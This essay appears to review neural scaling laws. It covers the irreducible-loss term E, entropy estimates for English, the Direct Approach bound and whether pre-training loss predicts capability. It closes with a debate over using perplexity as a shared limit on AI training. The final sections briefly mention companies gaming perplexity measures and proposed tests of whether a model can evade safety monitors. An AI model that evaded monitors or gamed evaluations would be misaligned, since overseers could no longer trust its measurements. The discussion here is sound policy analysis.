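The next term in the expansion is -(L0 - E)h². When h is 0.05, this term is about 0.02 nats, which Bryant and Liu consider smaller than typical fitting errors. But the approximation is worse for the smaller Chinchilla runs. At 10^19 FLOPs, the refit predicts a reducible loss of about 1.1 nats at the best model size, which corresponds to h = 0.15 and makes the full correction about 0.16 nats. The cap also creates an interaction by itself, because h/(1 + h) flattens as h rises. The same reduction in b/T^beta therefore lowers the loss more for a large model, whose h is smaller. Some of the interaction that Skaling describes could be the start of saturation.

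The overfitting part allows a larger model to do worse. With D fixed and unlimited training, b/T^beta vanishes, and setting the derivative of h with respect to N to zero gives the best model size:

N* = (alpha a D^delta / (gamma c))^(1/(alpha + gamma))

Bryant and Liu's fit to Muennighoff and colleagues' runs has alpha = 0.39, gamma = 0.79 and delta = 0.85. For 800 million unique tokens, it puts the best model size, N*, at about 600 million parameters. A model four times as large would have a loss about 0.3 nats higher, however long it trained. With ten times as much unique text, the best model would be about five times as large.

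Bryant and Liu compared the formula with earlier ones by holding out roughly the top tenth of each dataset by compute. The table gives the typical errors, in percent.

| Runs | Chinchilla | Muennighoff | Farseer | Saturating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Chinchilla | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Farseer | 2.2 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Gadre and colleagues | 3.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Porian and colleagues, Kaplan-style settings | 9.8 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 6.3 |
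| Muennighoff and colleagues, repeated text | 9.3 | 8.3 | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| TinyStories, repeated text | 16.7 | 7.9 | 12.7 | 18.3 |

The saturating formula did best on all five published datasets. It did worst on TinyStories, on which Bryant and Liu trained their own models for up to about 5,000 passes, and its error there was more than twice that of Muennighoff and colleagues' formula. An error of 6% on the other repeated runs is also large, since it amounts to about 0.18 nats when the loss is 3.

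Its success on one-pass data probably comes from the cap and a more flexible data term, and isn't evidence of overfitting. In the fit to the original Chinchilla runs, the overfitting part accounts for 64% of h at the centre of the data, but its gamma is only 0.01, so it hardly depends on model size. Since T equals D in these runs, it acts as a second power law in the amount of data. The fit can't separate the two power laws, so the 95% interval for beta is wide, from 0.11 to 5.1.

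The runs with repeated text provide better evidence and connect the new formula to classical theory. If gamma and delta were both 1, the overfitting part would be proportional to N/D, as in Barron's bound on the estimation error, apart from a logarithm. The fitted values of 0.79 and 0.85 are not far from 1, and Kaplan and colleagues' penalty for limited unique text, N^0.74/D, is similar. Lovelace and colleagues found a penalty that grows faster than linearly with the ratio of model size to unique data.

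Lin and colleagues conjectured that one-pass training hides the error that grows with N. Repetition could plausibly reveal this classical dependence, because each further pass brings the model closer to the best fit to the sample, including its chance patterns, and a larger model can fit more of those patterns. The separability assumption is therefore easier to defend for a single pass over fresh text than for repeated text, where a fit needs separate values of D and T for every run.

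## Extrapolating the fit to larger models

Hoffmann and colleagues' largest IsoFLOP budget was 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, so a forecast at 10^26 FLOPs, roughly the scale of current frontier models, extrapolates to about 33,000 times that budget. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic used less than 10^26 FLOPs for most of the Claude models it released in 2026. That figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), where a commenter adds that the largest Claude models may have used more.

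### One forecast under two sets of constants

The next table gives the compute-optimal model at 10^26 FLOPs under the unrounded 2022 constants and under the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues. Losses are in nats per token.

| | 2022 constants | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.42 trillion | 1.0 trillion |
| Tokens | 39 trillion | 16 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 93 | 16 |
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
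| Parameter term | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| Data term | 0.055 | 0.031 |
| Predicted loss | 1.795 | 1.880 |

The refit's forecast is 0.085 nats higher. Its larger E raises the forecast by 0.124 nats, and its smaller parameter and data terms lower it by 0.039. E makes up 94% of the predicted loss in the first column and 97% in the second, so the forecast at this scale depends mostly on the estimate of E.

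The two sets of constants give similar predictions within the range of the experiments. At 10^20 FLOPs, both predict a loss of 2.55 for the best model. At 10^26 FLOPs, the 2022 constants predict 1.795 and the refit predicts 1.880. The 2022 forecast is below the refit's E, so if the refit is right, no amount of compute would reach it. If the 2022 constants are right, a developer could reach 1.880 with about a fiftieth of the compute.

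The recommended model sizes also differ, by a factor of 2.4, but this has little effect on the loss. If the refit is right, training a model of the size computed from the 2022 constants gives a loss 0.003 nats higher than it could be. If the 2022 constants are right, using the size computed from the refit makes the loss 0.004 nats higher than it could be.

The loss also changes little across the refit's range of 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at this scale. The low end is a model with 2.0 trillion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens, and the high end is one with 0.65 trillion parameters trained on 26 trillion tokens. With the refit's constants, training at either end raises the loss by at most 0.002 nats. The choice has a much larger effect on the cost of running the model, which differs threefold, and on how much text the developer has to find.

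Putting the five excluded runs back changes the forecast to 2.3 trillion parameters, 7 trillion tokens and a loss of 1.93. This raises the predicted loss by 0.05 nats, and the increase again comes from E.

### Why E is the weakest part

No run in the fit has a loss close to E. At the largest IsoFLOP budget, the refit predicts a best loss of 2.22 nats, which is 0.40 above E. The fit therefore estimates E, the level at which the losses flatten out, from how they curve as they fall, and a change in beta and B can reproduce much of that curve. The standard error of E is 0.03 nats, about half the reducible loss that the refit predicts at 10^26 FLOPs.

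Small models give even less information about E. With the refit's constants, the parameter term alone is 1.16 nats for a model with 34 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues tested how this affects forecasts by fitting the formula to independent samples of 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The fitted laws agreed well near the data, but E varied widely between samples, and the forecasts diverged as model size increased. They conclude that estimates of E are unreliable until the losses begin to level off.

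This noise can change which of two designs looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep its internal values at a steady scale. Post-norm places them after each block's output rejoins the main stream, and pre-norm places them before the block. They fitted laws to models with 4 million and 34 million parameters and checked them on models with 134 million. When each design had its own E, post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm at sizes larger than any they had trained. When the two designs shared one E, pre-norm stayed ahead. Both versions predicted the 134-million-parameter models about equally well, so those models could not show which version was right. They chose pre-norm, which was ahead at sizes close to those they had trained and was easier to tune.

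Sharing E is reasonable here because both designs trained on the same text. It helps with comparing the designs but not with forecasting a single model's loss, since the shared value can still be wrong.

A better choice of runs could reduce the error. Lourie and colleagues treat the fit as a straight line on logarithmic axes and work out how a mistake at each model size affects the prediction at the target size. Mistakes at the smallest and largest sizes matter more than mistakes near the middle, as they would for any fitted line. Runs at the smallest size also take little compute, so a good design includes many of them. The team has derived this rule but not yet used it in a study. The straight line also leaves out the curvature that E causes, so the rule can guide where to spend tuning effort but doesn't solve the problem of estimating E.

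### Whether E is the entropy of text

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text. But entropy depends on which text, how much context the predictor sees and what unit it predicts. To compare values from different tokenisers, convert them to bits per byte:

bits per byte = (nats per token) / (0.693 × bytes per token)

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. In English text, nearly every character takes one byte.

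| Bytes per token | E, 2022 constants (bits per byte) | E, 2024 refit (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| 4.5 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Going from 3.5 to 4.5 bytes per token lowers the result by 22%, while the two sets of constants differ by only 7%. A paper that reports E without the average number of bytes per token therefore leaves out the larger source of variation.

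Researchers have estimated the entropy of English from human guesses since Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). Shannon had a person guess a text one letter at a time and used the number of guesses to bound the entropy. With 100 letters of context and an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, asked people to bet on the next letter and got about 1.3 bits. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019) ran a much larger guessing experiment with online workers and estimated 1.22 bits.

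At 4 bytes per token, the fitted values of E are about half of those last two estimates. No predictor can have an average loss below the entropy, so experiments that measure how well people predict text give an upper limit on it, and a lower E doesn't contradict them. Language models are already well below that limit. Under the refit, Chinchilla's loss is 1.97 nats per token, or 0.71 bits per byte, although this is on a mixture of web pages, books, news and code rather than the prose that Shannon used.

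Context length accounts for part of the difference. Shannon's 100 letters amount to about 22 tokens at 4.5 letters each. Cagnetta and colleagues modelled the gap between the entropy of the next token and its limit as shrinking as a power of the context length, with exponents of about 0.3. If that trend continued from 22 tokens to 2,000, the longer context would remove about three quarters of the gap that remains at 22 tokens. An E fitted to models with short contexts should therefore be higher than one fitted to models with long contexts, even on the same text.

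The corpus matters at least as much. OpenAI has measured losses below 0.8 on its own code, less than half of Chinchilla's E. Code is more predictable than prose, and the tokenisers differ. A commenter on the post *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* links E to the entropy of the dataset and expects the exponents to be more informative about the model and how it was trained.

Even with the text, context and units fixed, E may not equal the entropy, because its fitted value also absorbs errors in the formula. If the reducible loss falls more slowly at large scale than two power laws allow, an additive fit can match the slower fall by raising E. Something like this happened on the Farseer runs, where Skaling's one extra constant brought E close to zero. Volkova and colleagues' fits to five optimisers also gave different values of E, even though the text, and therefore its entropy, was the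 same.

Observed losses can show that a fitted E is too high, but they can't show that it is right. If a model's loss is reliably below E on text from the same distribution, then E is higher than the entropy, provided the text wasn't in the training data, where the model could have memorised it. A loss above E is compatible with any entropy below that loss.

### A power law with no floor

Leaving E out doesn't avoid the problem, because a pure power law amounts to assuming that E is zero. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* compares the Chinchilla formula with the pure power law of Kaplan and colleagues, rescaled to

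L = 26.387/C^0.05

so that the two curves can share a graph. With the two sets of Chinchilla constants alongside it, the best predicted loss at each budget is:

| Compute (FLOPs) | 2022 constants | 2024 refit | Pure power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 2.64 |
| 10^22 | 2.11 | 2.14 | 2.10 |
| 10^24 | 1.90 | 1.96 | 1.67 |
| 10^26 | 1.79 | 1.88 | 1.32 |
| Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0 |

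Between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOPs, the power law stays within 0.09 nats of the other two columns. At 10^26 FLOPs, it is about half a nat lower. It falls below the 2022 value of E at about 7 × 10^23 FLOPs and continues towards zero, where a model would predict every token with certainty. Kaplan and colleagues recognised that their law had to break down eventually. Text has some entropy, so a formula with a floor is better for a long extrapolation, although the fit estimates the height of the floor much less precisely than the losses in the data.

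### The Direct Approach

A developer can't tell from a forecast loss of 1.88 nats what the model will be able to do. *The Direct Approach* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) proposed a way to connect loss to capability. If E is the entropy of human text, then L minus E is the average KL divergence per token between human text and the model's predictions. This divergence measures how easily someone could tell the two apart.

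Imagine an ideal judge who knows both probability distributions and reads a text by a human, without knowing whether a person or the model wrote it. Each token adds L minus E nats, on average, to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the right answer. Starting from even odds, the judge reaches odds of 100 to 1 after about

k = ln(100)/(L - E)

tokens. For the best model at 10^26 FLOPs, that is 45 tokens with the 2022 constants and 73 with the refit.

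Barnett and Besiroglu argue that if a judge cannot tell a model's work from a person's over the full length of a task, such as writing a scientific paper, the model could do the task in the person's place. Human judges need more text than an ideal judge to tell the two apart, so the method also includes a slowdown factor, the number of tokens a person needs for each token the ideal judge needs. The result is an upper bound on the compute required, because a model could become useful while its writing is still easy to tell from a person's.

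To see how the assumptions affect the answer, take a paper of 5,000 tokens and the same odds of 100 to 1. These are the budgets at which the judge would need the whole paper:

| Slowdown factor | 2022 constants | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ideal judge) | 1.5 × 10^39 FLOPs | 1.9 × 10^36 FLOPs |
| 50 | 1.6 × 10^28 FLOPs | 5.6 × 10^26 FLOPs |

The refit lowers the bound by a factor of about 800 for the ideal judge and 29 for the slower one. The slowdown factor matters far more. Doubling it divides the required compute by 88 with the 2022 constants and by 49 with the refit, because the reducible loss falls slowly with compute. A tenfold uncertainty in the slowdown factor therefore makes the required compute uncertain by a factor of several hundred thousand.

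The ideal-judge figures also require a reducible loss of 0.0009 nats, which is a few hundredths of the standard error of E. Nobody knows whether the two power laws still hold when the loss is that close to E.

Another difficulty is that the loss measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote, while a judge of the model's writing gathers evidence at a rate given by the KL divergence in the opposite direction. The two directions give nearly equal values if the distributions are very close, but a model that occasionally writes something no person would write can have a low loss and still be detectable. When the model generates text, its early mistakes also become part of the context for everything that follows, which never happens when it predicts human text.

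Another doubt is whether a model that can imitate published papers can also do research. Matching the distribution of papers means reproducing their style, errors and typical quality, and much of the work behind a paper never appears in it. Conversely, later stages of training can teach a model to do research without making its text more like human text, which leaves the bound valid but makes it less useful as an estimate of when models will reach a given ability.

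### When equal loss means equal capability

A more modest approach is to measure ability directly and test whether loss predicts it. Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models pre-trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities. The finding held across changes in model size, architecture, tuning and tokeniser. Lourie's team checked it when comparing pre-norm and post-norm models. On several easy tests, including science questions for schoolchildren, accuracy varied with loss in the same way for both designs.

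Using loss as the intermediate step also avoids some of the irregularity of individual tasks. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale. Performance on some tasks jumps suddenly, and on others it falls before it rises. With fixed data, a developer can choose the design that reaches a given loss with the least compute, without forecasting performance on any particular task.

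The relationship between loss and capability changes when the training data changes. A model trained on more code may have a higher loss on novels and still be better at most of what its users want. The developer of a future 10^26 FLOP model will almost certainly train it on different text from that used in the fit, so the forecast loss won't correspond to the capabilities that today's models have at that loss.

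In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using combinations of model recipes and public corpora from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10^19 FLOPs per model. Because the training data differed, they compared average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of losses. At the largest budget, six years of better data improved scores as much as using 12 times the compute would, and six years of better models improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute. If the same holds at larger scales, a loss law fitted to one corpus leaves out most of the recent improvement in pre-training. However, those budgets are small, and benchmark scores are noisier than losses.

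### Perplexity as a proposed limit on AI development

The link between loss and capability became a policy question in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) contains the longest published extract of the proposal. Under the proposal, developers would commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supporting the idea.

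With the proposal, OpenAI published its own models' losses, which overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists as log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at values between 0.68 and 0.70.

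Without a value of E for OpenAI's evaluation text, the Chinchilla formula can't predict how much compute it would take to reach that window. Suppose the reducible loss falls with compute as it does in the 2024 refit and nothing else improves. If E were 0.5, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about 6 times the compute. If E were 0.6, it would take about 25 times, and if E were 0.7, no amount would be enough.

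An extrapolation from OpenAI's earlier models, with fixed constants and steady growth in compute, would have missed a recent acceleration in the fall of its pretraining loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The figures are losses on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that it had held out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. With fixed constants, the formula gives a smaller drop for each further tenfold increase in compute, so a sevenfold acceleration requires much faster growth in compute, better training methods, more suitable data, or some combination of these.

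Part of the acceleration might come from the choice of text. Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges the held-out set is small. OpenAI also changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which alone can shift the loss per token. Davidmanheim raises the same problem for comparisons between companies. Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens, so their loss per token is lower and they would appear closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this isn't hard, and they are right, since measuring loss in bits per byte removes the difference. A fair comparison would also need the same evaluation text for every company, and that text would have to be absent from all their training data.

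Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), written by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who also led the 2020 study of scaling laws. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pre-training. But loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as solving science problems and is rewarded for good results.

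*Anthropic の研究* (Faisal and oaoage, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 130 |
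| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points with almost no difference in loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to put a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. This doesn't contradict the finding that, on the same data, equal loss means equal capability, because that finding concerns models before reinforcement learning.

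According to oaoage's summary, the reply also objects that companies could change their measured loss through how they set up training or format the evaluation, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Different companies' losses also aren't directly comparable, because each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the curves can be compared.

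A company could game the measure. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to some tokens that occur, yet it could be highly capable. Subtler versions would be harder for an outside auditor to detect.

Ivanov also estimated how much capability can grow while loss stays the same, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's capability index from its release date and its base model's loss, adjusted for the tokeniser. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a limit on loss could at most halve the rate of progress.

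The estimate was about the same whether the loss was measured on web text, code or a miscellaneous mixture, which makes Ord's concern about code less pressing, at least for open-weight models. But the release date stands in for everything other than loss that changed over those 18 months, including better pre-training text as well as reinforcement learning, so the 52% doesn't measure reinforcement learning alone. If a limit blocked other ways to improve models, developers might also put much more effort into later training, and then the past rate would be too low.

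METR has suggested another reason why loss and capability can diverge. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), its researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, such as those in a long chain of reasoning. This could explain why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in 2026 while two capability indexes stayed on trend.

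Kaplan proposes replacing a single limit on loss with several measurements, which Faisal describes: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results. Loss would still be useful because it is available before later training begins and a developer can forecast it from smaller runs. The forecast would need a law fitted to the company's current data and training recipe, and its interval would need to include the uncertainty in E.
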